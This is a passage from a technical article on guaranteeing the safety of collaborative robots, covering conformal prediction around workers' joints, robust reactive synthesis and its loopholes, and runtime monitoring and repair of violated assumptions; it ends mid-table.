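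In general, for n recorded cases and a permitted failure rate ε, the margin is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves this with the same argument about rankings. The argument works for any model, since a bad model simply produces large margins. But guaranteeing a 99.99% success rate with a finite margin requires at least 9,999 recorded cases.

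Exchangeability is the condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones. More precisely, every ordering of the old and new cases must be equally likely. The condition probably fails if the engineer recorded workers in the morning and the robot runs on the night shift.

Even when the guarantee holds, the 90% is an average and, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out, does not apply to each individual case. If ten workers use the cell equally often, the spheres could contain the hand 99% of the time for nine of them and 9% of the time for the tenth, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The true rate also depends on which cases the engineer recorded. With 99 recorded cases, it is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a stricter form of the guarantee to allow for this variation.

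### Smaller safety zones around a worker

In April 2026, Thumm, Althoff and three colleagues applied conformal prediction to SARA shield, the safety software that stops an arm before anyone can touch it. As *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* explains, their system works as follows:

1. Cameras record the worker 25 times a second, and a neural network locates 13 joints of her body.
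2. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict where each joint will be over the next 0.4 s, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The software draws a sphere around each predicted position. The radius is the network's estimated uncertainty multiplied by a factor that comes from conformal prediction, so the spheres grow when the network is less sure.
4. SARA shield checks the arm's planned movement against these spheres. If it needs to look further ahead than the predictions go, it expands the last sphere at 2.0 m/s.

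Thumm's team chose the factors so that each sphere should contain its joint 99.99% of the time. They then tested the system on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements, and compared it with the usual speed limit, here 2.0 m/s.

| Method | Median volume of the safety zone | Joint positions outside it, per million | Dangerous failures per ten million hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
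| Speed limit of 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 5 | 1.6 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.090 m³ | 160 | 9.5 |
| Conformal prediction, one factor for all joints and times | 0.413 m³ | 1 | 0.2 |
| The same networks without conformal prediction | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 | 161,000 |

The zones were 7.6 times smaller than those based on the speed limit, but the bound on dangerous failures was higher. The networks' own uncertainty estimates are not enough, because without the correction the bound is about one dangerous failure every 62 hours (last row).

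A failure is dangerous if the arm touches the person during a movement that SARA shield had approved. Thumm's team estimated how often this would happen by multiplying three rates. SARA shield makes 900,000 checks an hour. In 1.3% of the test predictions, at least one joint was outside its sphere. The team placed these failed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm 265 billion times, and four of these placements led to a dangerous contact. Together, the rates give about 1.8 dangerous failures per ten million hours. Allowing for chance variation in the tests raised the estimate to 9.5, with 99.999% confidence.

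Designers of collaborative robots commonly aim for performance level d in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which permits fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The system meets this limit, but the team calls that "necessary but not sufficient" for certification. The standard also sets hardware requirements, such as protection against faults, and the system has no backup if a component fails.

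The bound also depends on how long people spend in the robot's path. In the simulation, this was 2.3 minutes per hour, but a worker who takes parts from the arm all day might be there for 23 minutes per hour. If dangerous failures rise in proportion, the bound becomes 95 per ten million hours, well over the limit. The version with a single factor would still pass, but its zones are typically only 1.7 times smaller than those based on the speed limit. In the 5% of cases where its zones are largest, they are about twice as large as those based on the speed limit.

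### A detector for unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction does not protect against situations unlike those in the recordings, so Thumm's team added detectors that flag unfamiliar camera images and movements. The predictor needs 50 poses in a row, so if 5% of images were flagged and discarded, the system would be unable to make a new prediction 92% of the time. It therefore fills the gap with the pose it had predicted earlier, and resumes making new predictions after three good images in a row. On the recordings, this reduced interruptions by 24% compared with waiting for 50 good images, and increased the average prediction error by only 2%.

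The detectors made the system smoother, but there is little evidence that they made it safer. They caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in the test. They were much better at distinguishing images of people from images of tigers, which the team used as unfamiliar inputs, and normal movements from movements with shuffled frames. A worker who moves in a slightly unusual way is harder to detect, and probably more common. The conformal guarantee also does not cover the substitute poses, because the team did not calibrate the system on them.

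The team also ran the system on a real arm. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, though they do not report how many tests they ran.

### From an assumption about bodies to one about data

The speed limit is an assumption about bodies. Conformal prediction replaces most of it with an assumption about data, namely that the worker moves like the people in the recordings. (Some of the old assumption remains, since Thumm's team removed all movements faster than 2.0 m/s from the test data.)

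Thumm's team calibrated the spheres on recordings of only one person and tested them on recordings of only one other. Joints were outside their spheres 1.6 times as often as intended, which may be due to chance or a real difference between the two people. The 99.999% confidence accounts only for chance in the tests, not for the possibility that factory workers move differently from the person in the test recordings.

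An assumption about data is also harder to check than the speed limit, which a single measurement of a hand moving at 3 m/s would refute. The conformal guarantee allows for an occasional large error, so an engineer would have to count errors over many predictions to notice that exchangeability no longer held. Such a change is likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why conformal guarantees do not strictly hold once a robot is in use.

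The robot can cause such a change itself. Engineers usually record people around a robot that does not yet use the new safety margins. Once the robot uses them, it moves differently, and people respond differently. Binny and Dixit demonstrated this in a simulation with three vehicles that predicted and avoided one another. They set margins that the vehicles' positions should have exceeded 10% of the time. When the vehicles started using those margins, their positions exceeded them 40.4% of the time. In a two-vehicle simulation, the margins were instead so large that the vehicles sometimes got stuck.

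To fix this, Binny and Dixit record new data with the new margins, recalibrate, and repeat until the margins settle. They prove that this works if each change in the margins causes a small enough change in behaviour. After four rounds in which they also retrained the predictor, the three vehicles exceeded the margins 7.1% of the time, compared with 11% without retraining. Without retraining, the margins also began to shift again if the process continued. With real workers, every round would require running a robot with margins already known to be wrong, and the workers might behave differently again by the next round.

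Another approach adjusts the margin continuously, enlarging it after each miss and reducing it when predictions are accurate. In crowd-navigation tests where people's behaviour had changed, *CoCoNav* (2026) found that a standard method of this kind repeatedly raised its margin to infinity, which leaves a robot no safe path. With either of two methods that kept the margin within bounds, the robot reached the goal every time. But a bounded margin can be too small if behaviour changes enough.

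Binny and Dixit also cite results that give the worst possible failure rate after a change of known size. To use them, a designer has to assume how much people's behaviour may change.

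## Designing guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation

Somebody will eventually break a designer's assumption, whether it is a top speed, reasonable conduct or behaviour like that in past recordings. From then on, a controller that satisfies only Ass → Gua may do anything. A designer can instead decide in advance how much of the guarantee should still hold after a violation, and use synthesis software to build a controller that ensures this.

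The usual aim is for a small violation to weaken the guarantee only slightly. But Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019) note in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* that researchers have formalized this idea in many ways that cannot be compared with one another.

### Four goals for a controller

Bloem and colleagues compare a controller to a coach who promises the owners of a team to win a match, provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. (A footnote names two Italian coaches who attacked their own players in 2012 and 2013, probably for other reasons.) A controller that forces the other side to break an assumption is doing the same thing. Bloem and colleagues therefore set four goals:

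- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no controller can fulfil the guarantees against every behaviour, fulfil them when the actual behaviour allows it.
- Cooperate: where possible, help the other side to keep the assumptions.

A lazy controller fails to do something it could have enforced. A controller that gives up stops trying because it cannot enforce success, even though it might still succeed if the other side does not behave in the worst possible way. Suppose the arm in the cell holds out a part and the worker has to take it. No controller can make her take it, so a synthesis tool may treat all controllers as equally bad, even though an arm that keeps holding out parts has a better chance of success than one that never does. A controller is "dominant"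 if it succeeds in every case in which any other controller would. According to Bloem and colleagues, finding a dominant controller for a single system, where one exists, takes no longer in the worst case than ordinary LTL synthesis.

Bloem and colleagues express some of these goals as tables of scores. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantee | Plain implication | Don't be lazy | Cooperate |
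|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hold | fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A controller that makes the worker break an assumption and then violates its own guarantee gets the highest score under the plain implication and the lowest score in the last column.

The last column also ranks failing a worker who kept to the rules as better than failing one who did not. This makes sense for the case Bloem and colleagues have in mind, where the "environment" is another component of the same machine, so a double failure means that more of the machine is broken. It makes little sense for injuries, because hitting a careful worker is no better than hitting a careless one.

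Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches to synthesis and found that none met all four goals. They suspected that no perfect solution exists, since the right balance may depend on the application.

### A stricter reading of "if ... then"

One improvement comes with a popular specification format called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has three kinds of condition on each side of the arrow:

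(initial ∧ safety ∧ liveness assumptions) → (initial ∧ safety ∧ liveness guarantees)

The initial conditions describe the first step. Each safety condition has the form G ψ, where ψ may refer only to the present step and the next one. Each liveness condition has the form G F ψ, meaning that ψ is true infinitely often. The rule that a hand is never in the arm's path fits this format directly. The delivery requirement, G (*request* → F *offered*), needs an extra variable, say *waiting*, which becomes true when the worker asks for a part and false when she is offered one. The designer then requires G F ¬*waiting*.

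These restrictions make synthesis much faster. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) gives the worst-case time as doubly exponential in the length of the specification for full LTL, and singly exponential for GR(1). If these times were exactly 2^(2ⁿ) and 2ⁿ steps for a specification of length n, a specification of length 10 would take a 309-digit number of steps in full LTL and 1,024 steps in GR(1).

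GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter form of implication from assumptions to guarantees. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, so it must not break a guarantee now even if it can force the environment to break an assumption later.

The strict reading can rule out the motionless arm described earlier. That arm satisfies the plain implication because the worker must either repeat a request too soon or stop asking. Suppose the arm must answer every request within ten steps. This is a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite moment. If the worker waits patiently, the arm fails on the strict reading because it misses the deadline before she has broken any safety assumption.

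However, if the requirement is only that a part must come eventually, the motionless arm still passes. It never misses a deadline, so it never breaks a safety guarantee, and the worker still cannot keep both of her assumptions. The strict reading also does not protect a worker who does reach in, because once she has broken a safety assumption, the controller no longer has to meet any of its guarantees.

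### Robots that win by blocking others

Ehlers and Raman show how a robot could exploit this loophole. Two robots share a small grid. The first must keep travelling between the two lower corners, and the designer assumes that when the robots are next to each other, the second will eventually move if the first does not. In some positions, the first robot can block the second from moving. The assumption then fails, and the first robot no longer has to go anywhere.

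To find positions from which the controller can win by forcing an assumption to fail, the designer replaces the guarantees with one that nothing can satisfy, G F *false*, and runs the synthesis tool again. Any position from which the controller can still win is one of these. Ehlers and Raman then changed the assumption so that the second robot also satisfies it by being in the top row, where it might get stuck. After this change, the test no longer found any position from which the first robot could win this way.

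The designer can make a similar change for the arm by assuming that the worker will ask for another part after each one she receives, rather than that she will keep asking forever. An arm that never moves then fails, because the worker can make one request and wait forever without breaking any assumption.

The test matters more when the other party is a person. Schlossman and colleagues assumed that anybody in their robot's way would have moved by the next time step. A synthesized controller could satisfy a specification that includes this assumption by trapping someone in a corner, where they can't move and the assumption fails.

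Roboticists still run into this problem. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized high-level controllers that choose a robot's next action after the last one succeeds or fails. A planned movement may fail because of a closed door, for example, or perception may fail because of a broken camera. The team compared several ways of writing the specifications in four settings: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects, and a quadcopter.

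One formulation assumed that retries turn out fairly and added a memory of which actions were unfinished. Some of its controllers satisfied their specifications but could enter loops from which they could never reach the goal. Only one formulation, which had no such memory, produced usable controllers in all six comparisons. Conner and colleagues' software therefore tests for forced violations before synthesis, then searches each controller for deadlocks and inescapable loops. If it finds either, it does not turn the controller into a program for the robot. The researchers flew a real quadcopter with controllers that had passed.

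These checks catch controllers that satisfy the specification as written but are useless in practice. As Conner and colleagues point out, the checks do not show that the other side can always satisfy its assumptions.

### Counting failures on both sides

To keep a controller from becoming lazy, the designer can limit how many mistakes it may make for each mistake by the other side. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, call a system robust if a finite amount of error by the environment leads to only a finite amount of error by the system. A system is k-robust if there is a constant d such that, at every moment of every run,

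d_s ≤ k · d_e + d

where d_e is the environment's total error so far and d_s is the system's. A smaller k is better. Every robust system with finitely many states is k-robust for some k.

Their example has two clients, which could be two workers who share one arm. Assume that the workers never ask at the same time. The arm must serve each request in the next step and can serve only one worker at a time. All three of the following controllers satisfy the plain implication:

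| After both workers ask at once | Failures by the arm per double request |
|---|---|
| The arm may ignore the second worker forever. | no limit |
| The arm serves neither request, then carries on. | 2 |
| The arm serves the first worker, then carries on. | 1 |

The first controller has a common fault. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report that synthesis tools several times gave them systems with a "sulk state", which the system enters after the environment's first mistake and never leaves.

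The third controller has the best ratio, but it always favours the same worker. If both workers kept asking at the same time, the second would never get a part. The designer would have to add a separate requirement to share parts fairly.

The designer also decides what counts as one failure. If a worker asks twice in a row and gets nothing, the arm has failed once or twice, depending on how the designer restarts the count after a failure. Some failures can count more than others.

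Counting failures over time works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, because a requirement that something eventually happens never fails at a particular moment. For liveness, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues instead divide the number of liveness guarantees the system breaks by the number of liveness assumptions the environment breaks. This ratio does not account for recovery, because whether a liveness property is broken depends on the whole infinite run.

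### Recovering in finite time

Another definition concerns how long the effects of a violation last. *Robustness of sequential circuits* (Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues, 2010) divides a digital circuit's inputs into control inputs and disturbances, and defines the circuit as robust if the effect of an occasional disturbance disappears after a finite time.

In the cell, this means comparing two runs with the same requests, where the worker briefly reaches in during only one of them. After some fixed number of steps, the arm must behave identically in both. An arm could meet this definition by stopping until she withdraws and then catching up, but not if it never returns to normal operation.

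An arm that stays slow for the rest of the day after someone reaches in would also do badly, because it takes so long to return to normal. If it stayed slow permanently, it would fail outright. But someone who has reached in once may well do it again, so a safety engineer might want the arm to stay slow.

In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues offer a weaker form of recovery for GR(1) specifications. Their tool builds controllers for which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. Such a controller must eventually recover after the last assumption violation, but has no fixed deadline for doing so.

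### Tolerating a fixed number of lapses

A designer may want the guarantees to hold in full despite small violations. Huang, Peled and colleagues proposed a property called k-resilience in *Rapid recovery for systems with scarce faults*, and Ehlers and Topcu (2014) adapted it to GR(1) in *Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis*. A k-resilient controller fulfils all its guarantees as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between consecutive quiet periods, and each quiet period is long enough for the system to recover. The total number of violations may be infinite.

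A system can tolerate more lapses in some assumptions than in others, and tolerating lapses in one may reduce its tolerance for lapses in another. Ehlers and Topcu's method lists every combination of tolerances in which none can be raised without lowering another, and the designer picks one.

The three assumptions about the cell differ greatly in how much violation a controller can tolerate. If the gripper loses a part, the arm can fetch another, and the worker still gets her part eventually. If the tray is empty, the arm can wait for someone to refill it. But no controller can tolerate even one reach into the path of a moving arm, because the reach itself breaks the guarantee G (*underway* → ¬*hand*).

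Ehlers and Raman use this analysis to find mistakes in specifications. In their example, a delivery robot moves around a grid with an obstacle. When it receives an order to move, it must eventually visit a target area, and it must never hit the obstacle. The assumptions are:

1. The robot's horizontal position changes as it requested.
2. The robot's vertical position changes as it requested.
3. The robot never jumps more than one cell in either direction.
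4. Orders come only when the robot has just signalled that it is ready.

The target area is one cell from the obstacle, so the designer would expect the robot to tolerate one glitch in the first two assumptions. The tool calculated that it could tolerate five, because no guarantee required the robot ever to signal that it was ready. The robot could therefore avoid all orders and stay far from the obstacle. After Ehlers and Raman added such a guarantee, the number fell to one.

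A robot can have a high tolerance because it has little to do, as when a parked arm tolerates any number of dropped parts.

A k-resilient guarantee holds in full for up to k lapses and may fail completely after one more, so it does not weaken gradually either. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, instead add recovery moves to a robot's controller, so that the robot continues toward its goals after a violation whenever it can. Bloem and colleagues explain that a k-resilient controller plans its normal behaviour to survive as many violations as possible, while added recovery moves only do what is possible from wherever the robot happens to be. For instance, a k-resilient delivery robot might take a longer route around an obstacle every day in case of a glitch.

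A designer can sometimes avoid the need for tolerance by assuming less. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, give the example of a controller that shares a data bus between two devices on a chip. Its designer assumed that the bus would always be active, but the controller can fulfil every guarantee if the bus only becomes active again and again, because the devices only need access eventually. Similarly, if the arm waits at an empty tray, the designer of the cell can replace G *stocked*, "the tray always has a part in it", with G F *stocked*, "the tray has a part in it again and again", so that a temporarily empty tray breaks no assumption.

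### Robust linear temporal logic

The definitions so far need extra information from the designer, such as error costs or a number of lapses. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted a definition that needs only the original formula. Their logic has the same formulas as LTL, but a formula can have five truth values instead of two. For G p, where p is a basic statement, the values are:

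| Value | When p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | at infinitely many steps, but it also fails at infinitely many |
| 0001 | at only finitely many steps |
| 0000 | never |

The four digits show whether G p, F G p, G F p and F p are true in ordinary LTL. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are degrees of falsehood. F p has only two values, since p either happens at some point or does not.

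An implication is true if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise, the implication has the guarantee's value. So if the worker breaks a rule only finitely often, the arm may break its own rule only finitely often.

To see how this works in the cell, let one step stand for a whole trip of the arm, so that *underway* is true at every step. The specification is

G (*underway* → ¬*reach*) → G (*underway* → ¬*hand*)

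A careful arm sets off only when its path is clear, so a hand is in its path only on trips during which the worker reaches in. A reckless arm behaves the same way until she first reaches in. After that, it no longer waits for her to press the buttons, so a hand is in its path on at least every second trip.

| The worker reaches in | Assumption | Careful arm: guarantee | Careful arm: whole formula | Reckless arm: guarantee | Reckless arm: whole formula |
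|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on one trip | 0111 | 0111 | 1111 | 0011 | **0011** |
| on every tenth trip, forever | 0011 | 0011 | 1111 | 0011 | 1111 |
| on every trip | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 |

In ordinary LTL, the formula is true in all six cases. In robust LTL, it is false only in the case where the worker made a single mistake and the arm responded by endangering her forever. This is the most important case to rule out, and robust LTL does so without requiring the designer to supply any costs.

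The second row shows a weakness. The worker reaches in on a tenth of the trips, and the reckless arm has a hand in its path on half of them, but the values are equal because both counts are infinite. A ratio would distinguish the two arms. In the third row, the assumption has the lowest possible value, so any arm satisfies the formula.

Robust LTL also grades the delivery requirement, G (*request* → F *offered*). A value of 0111 means that the arm misses at least one request but keeps delivering forever if the worker keeps asking forever. A value of 0011 means that the arm is certain to keep delivering only if, from some point on, she asks at every step.

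Neider and colleagues add time limits to robust LTL. A designer can then distinguish between an arm that always offers the next part within k steps and one that does so only from some point on. But to keep the problem solvable, they had to leave out implication, so a designer cannot write Ass → Gua directly in the combined logic.

### What the methods cost

| Method | What the designer adds to the specification | Worst-case computation |
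|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failures | error costs, and how to restart the count | polynomial in the size of the game and the largest cost |
| Recovery in finite time | which inputs are disturbances | polynomial in the number of states, to check a finished system |
| k-resilience | a choice of which lapses to tolerate | for a closely related problem, polynomially more than ordinary synthesis |
| Robust LTL | nothing | doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as for LTL |

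The rows use different measures. The "game" in the first row is a graph of all the situations the robot and its environment can get into, and the graph's size can grow exponentially with the length of the specification.

Checking a finished controller for recovery takes fairly little computation. Lecture slides from Saarland University bound the number of steps by the number of pairs of states, times the number of control inputs, times the square of the number of disturbance inputs. For a controller with 128 states, four control inputs and two disturbance inputs, that is about 132,000 steps.

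To check a robust LTL formula, verification tools first translate it into an automaton, a machine that recognises the runs satisfying the formula. If the formula has n distinct parts, the automaton's size grows roughly as 2ⁿ for ordinary LTL and 5ⁿ for robust LTL. In *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) reduce the robust LTL bound to at most 3ⁿ for a large class of formulas. With ten parts, these bounds are about 1,000, 9.8 million and 59,000 respectively. They report that checking robust LTL took relatively little extra work in their experiments.

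### When a small violation is a serious injury

Robust LTL distinguishes only between zero, finitely many and infinitely many violations, as Anevlavis and colleagues confirm. If the worker reached in on each of an arm's 1.2 million trips over ten years and then never again, the assumption would have the value 0111, the same as if she had reached in once. Every real robot eventually stops working, so the number of violations is always finite. The distinction between finite and infinite is still useful for design, because it excludes controllers that cannot return to normal operation.

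A bigger problem is that none of these counts measures harm. Suppose the worker reaches in once, the arm breaks her wrist, and everything runs normally from then on. In robust LTL, the assumption and the guarantee both have the value 0111, so the implication is fully true. The arm has also recovered in finite time, and its long-run ratio of failures is zero because a finite number of failures doesn't affect that ratio.

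Suppose nobody reaches in, but the tray is empty every morning and the first part of the day always arrives slightly after its deadline. If this went on forever, the requirement to meet every deadline would have the value 0011, which is worse than the value for a broken wrist.

The injury would count as a failure under only one of the four definitions, k-resilience, because it permits no broken guarantees within its limit. But no controller for the cell can be resilient to a reach.

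A designer can give failures different costs. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues allow this, and suggest that serving two clients at once might cost more than ignoring a request. In the cell, a late part could cost 1 and an injury 1,000,000. But a controller that minimised total cost would then allow an injury if preventing it made more than a million parts late. High costs can also make the computation much longer, since its worst-case time grows with the largest cost. And a single injury would still not change the long-run ratio, however high its finite cost.

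An infinite cost would not vanish, but if the designer put one on breaking G (*underway* → ¬*hand*), no robust controller would exist, because the worker can break that guarantee by reaching in. The designer has to put the cost on the harm instead, such as a hard impact, which a controller can prevent even when it cannot keep her hand away.

Bloem and colleagues doubt that one number can capture how desirable a system is. A designer can avoid trading injuries against late parts by ranking the requirements. The designer then compares controllers on the most important requirement first, and on the next only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to robot motion. Signal temporal logic suits the task because it can also measure how far a requirement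 is from being met. If the arm must stay 30 cm from a person and comes within 28 cm, the requirement fails by 2 cm.

If requirements are ranked and the first is to minimize the risk of contact, keeping the arm parked satisfies it best, and the second requirement never affects the choice of controller. Ranking works better when the first requirement is a threshold that many useful controllers can meet, such as a limit on the energy of any impact.

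Kress-Gazit and colleagues want a ranking of social failures. That ranking would have to come from studies of people, because the formulas contain no information about which failures people mind more.

Tabuada and Neider could answer that they meant to spare designers from having to choose a numerical measure of violation. Anevlavis and colleagues add that it is not always clear which measure will produce the behaviour a designer wants. This is a good argument for robust LTL when nobody knows how serious each failure is. But engineers already have measured impact limits for industrial arms, so ignoring them would save little effort.

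They could use those limits and keep the structure of robust LTL. For two "always" statements, its implication amounts to four ordinary implications joined by "and", each with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee than the one before. A designer can write a similar series in physical terms:

| If the worker | then the arm |
|---|---|
| keeps clear while the arm is under way | never has a hand in its path, and delivers every part |
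| reaches in at up to 2 m/s | stops before it touches her |
| does anything at all | never carries more than 0.49 joules, Thumm and colleagues' limit for a blunt impact on a hand |

Each row needs its own proof, and the last one makes the arm slower even when everybody keeps clear. The designer still has to judge whether 0.49 joules is the right limit for this worker and this tool. But a worse violation now leads to a worse outcome for the worker, and a mistake about her top speed no longer removes every protection.

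Most of the robot examples above involve violations by machines or surroundings, such as a blocked robot, a closed door, or a position that changes unexpectedly. It is fairly easy to build in tolerance for such faults, because a gripper that drops a part can try again. When a person reaches into the path of a moving arm, the controller cannot undo the violation, and how badly she gets hurt depends on the arm's speed and how soon it stops.

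## Detecting a broken assumption and repairing the plan

A controller can tolerate a lapse in its assumptions only if its designer planned for it, and no designer can foresee everything that will happen around a robot over ten years. Some researchers therefore let the controller rely on its assumptions, use a runtime monitor to check whether they still hold, and change the specification when one fails.

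### One model for the proof and the monitor

A monitor is most useful if it checks exactly the assumptions the proof relies on. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) proposed generating both the monitor and the model used in the proof from a single description of the surroundings. They tried this on a cruise-control program that receives reports on whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.

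If any combination of the four can occur, the proof has to cover sixteen cases at each step. Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. Ten of the sixteen combinations fit both assumptions. In a longer paper, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), they report that the assumptions reduced the model from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the proof time from 31 minutes to 8.

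They then changed the program so that it would never override the driver. They wanted to prove that the car would always, eventually, either believe that conditions were safe or be braking. This holds only under the assumptions, because otherwise a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. But in a motorway simulator, the researchers could still crash the car by accelerating when it was unsafe.

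At every moment, the shared description determines which events may come next, and the monitor reports an error if anything else happens. The monitor logged the unsafe acceleration as it occurred, so the researchers knew that the car was now in what they call an "unverified state".

During testing, a developer can respond to such a report by correcting the assumption and redoing the proof. For a system already in use, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or reasoning again about whether the system is safe. Handing over control would not help in their example, because the human is the one pressing the accelerator. They also point out that some violations are harmless. For example, a driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption but may not cause a crash. They leave open how a monitor could distinguish harmless violations from dangerous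 ones.

### Assumptions that no monitor can see fail

A safety assumption fails at a specific step. In GR(1), the specification format described earlier, each safety assumption refers only to the current step and the next, so a monitor can check it with two consecutive observations and a record of what the robot was doing between them.

A liveness assumption, like a liveness guarantee, never fails at a particular step. If a designer assumes that an aisle will be clear again and again, a pallet that blocks it for a week doesn't prove the assumption false, because someone may still move the pallet tomorrow. Georgescu and colleagues judge finite recordings with an operator called "weak eventually", which means that something happens during the recording or could still happen after it. They define it as "true W φ", where p W q means that p holds until q happens, or holds forever. Since "true"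 always holds, every finite recording satisfies the formula, whatever φ is.

Adding a deadline makes such an assumption possible to monitor, as it does for a guarantee. But it also makes the assumption stronger, since nothing may now block the aisle for more than ten minutes.

### An obstacle in the aisle

Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, automated the whole process of detection and repair. Their introductory example is a workspace with four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. A robot in Assembly has to reach Loading without ever being in the same region as an obstacle, which stands in Walkway. The robot has one skill, *move1*, which takes it to Loading through Aisle. The designer assumes that the obstacle never moves. For Walkway, this assumption is

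G (*walkway* → X *walkway*)

where *walkway* means that the obstacle is in Walkway and X means "at the next step". While the robot is still in Assembly, somebody moves the obstacle to Aisle. The software then does the following:

1. It detects the violation. Before the robot set off, the software had translated each safety assumption into a constraint for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The monitor now gives Z3 the assumption and three facts: the state before, the skill in use, and the state after. The obstacle was in Walkway and no longer is, so the conditions contradict each other.
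2. It stops the skill and relaxes the assumption to G ((*walkway* → X *walkway*) ∨ *seen*). Here *seen* describes exactly what the monitor observed: the robot was in Assembly and using *move1* when the obstacle went from Walkway to Aisle.
3. It tests whether any controller can still guarantee the task from the current state. None can, because the robot's only skill leads into Aisle, where the obstacle now is.
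4. It searches for a new skill by randomly changing where existing skills start and end. It finds *move2*, which goes through Walkway. A motion planner then has to turn the skill into a physical movement. If it can't, the software rules out that skill and keeps searching.
5. It synthesises a new controller that uses *move2*, along with a new monitor for the revised assumptions.

If the search fails, the robot stops and the software informs the user. It never weakens the guarantees.

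Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the software on a Stretch, a one-armed mobile robot made by Hello Robot. The robot had to take a cup to an assembly table when it was full and to a loading table when it was empty. They caused three violations in one run.

| What happened | New skills | Relaxation | Search for skills | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot was about to put a block. | Put the block where the stone had been. | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
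| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it. | Drive back toward the loading table, in two moves. | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone appeared in the robot's path. | Drive around the cone, in three moves. | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time, after 12 to 98 seconds of computation. The search is random, so its results vary. In another run, it took 38 seconds to repair the second violation but needed only one new skill.

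Detection was easy in the demonstration because a motion-capture system supplied the position of every object and a person typed in whether the cup was full. None of the violated assumptions was about how a person moves, and Meng and Kress-Gazit leave assumptions about human behaviour to future work.

Their relaxation method would probably work poorly for people, because it admits only the exact event the monitor recorded. If the worker in the robot cell reaches in during one particular arm movement, the relaxed assumption allows her to do so again only in the same state and during the same movement. The search could therefore "repair" the task by choosing a slightly different movement, for which the model still includes the assumption that she keeps clear. A human engineer would draw the more general conclusion that this worker sometimes reaches in.

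### Waiting for the obstacle to move

Wong and colleagues, whose recovery moves came up earlier, also relax violated assumptions during operation. According to Meng and Kress-Gazit, this earlier method first builds a controller that tolerates temporary violations where possible. If no controller can guarantee the task under the relaxed assumptions, the method differs by asking the user for a new assumption. In the four-region example, the user would have to promise that the obstacle will repeatedly be out of Aisle. The robot would then wait for the obstacle to leave and continue with *move1*.

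The better method depends on the obstacle. If a colleague has stopped in the aisle to answer the phone, waiting is quicker than a minute of computation, and a user may know that the colleague will soon move on. If the obstacle is a pallet that nobody intends to move, the robot needs another route. The user's assurance that the obstacle will move is a liveness assumption, so if it is wrong, no monitor will ever report a violation, and the robot may wait indefinitely.

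Wong and colleagues' method can also help a designer who doesn't know what to assume. The designer starts with a set of candidate assumptions, and the software revises each one when the robot observes something that contradicts it. This seems reasonable for learning where furniture stands, but it is a poor way to find out whether workers reach into the path of a robot arm, because the software corrects that assumption only after someone has done so.

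### How long a repair takes

Searching for new skills becomes much slower as the workspace grows. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *INPROVF* that the formal method took an average of 144 seconds in a small factory model with 37 variables. In three larger models, with 64 to 79 variables, it never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When they removed the limit for one violation, the program ran for over five hours before running out of memory.

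Their own system gives a language model plain-English descriptions of the workspace, the controller and the violation, and the model proposes the new skills. A formal tool then checks whether these skills make it possible to guarantee the task. If they don't, the tool identifies which safety rule a skill breaks or which goal the robot can't reach, and the language model tries again, up to five times.

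| Version | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 97% |
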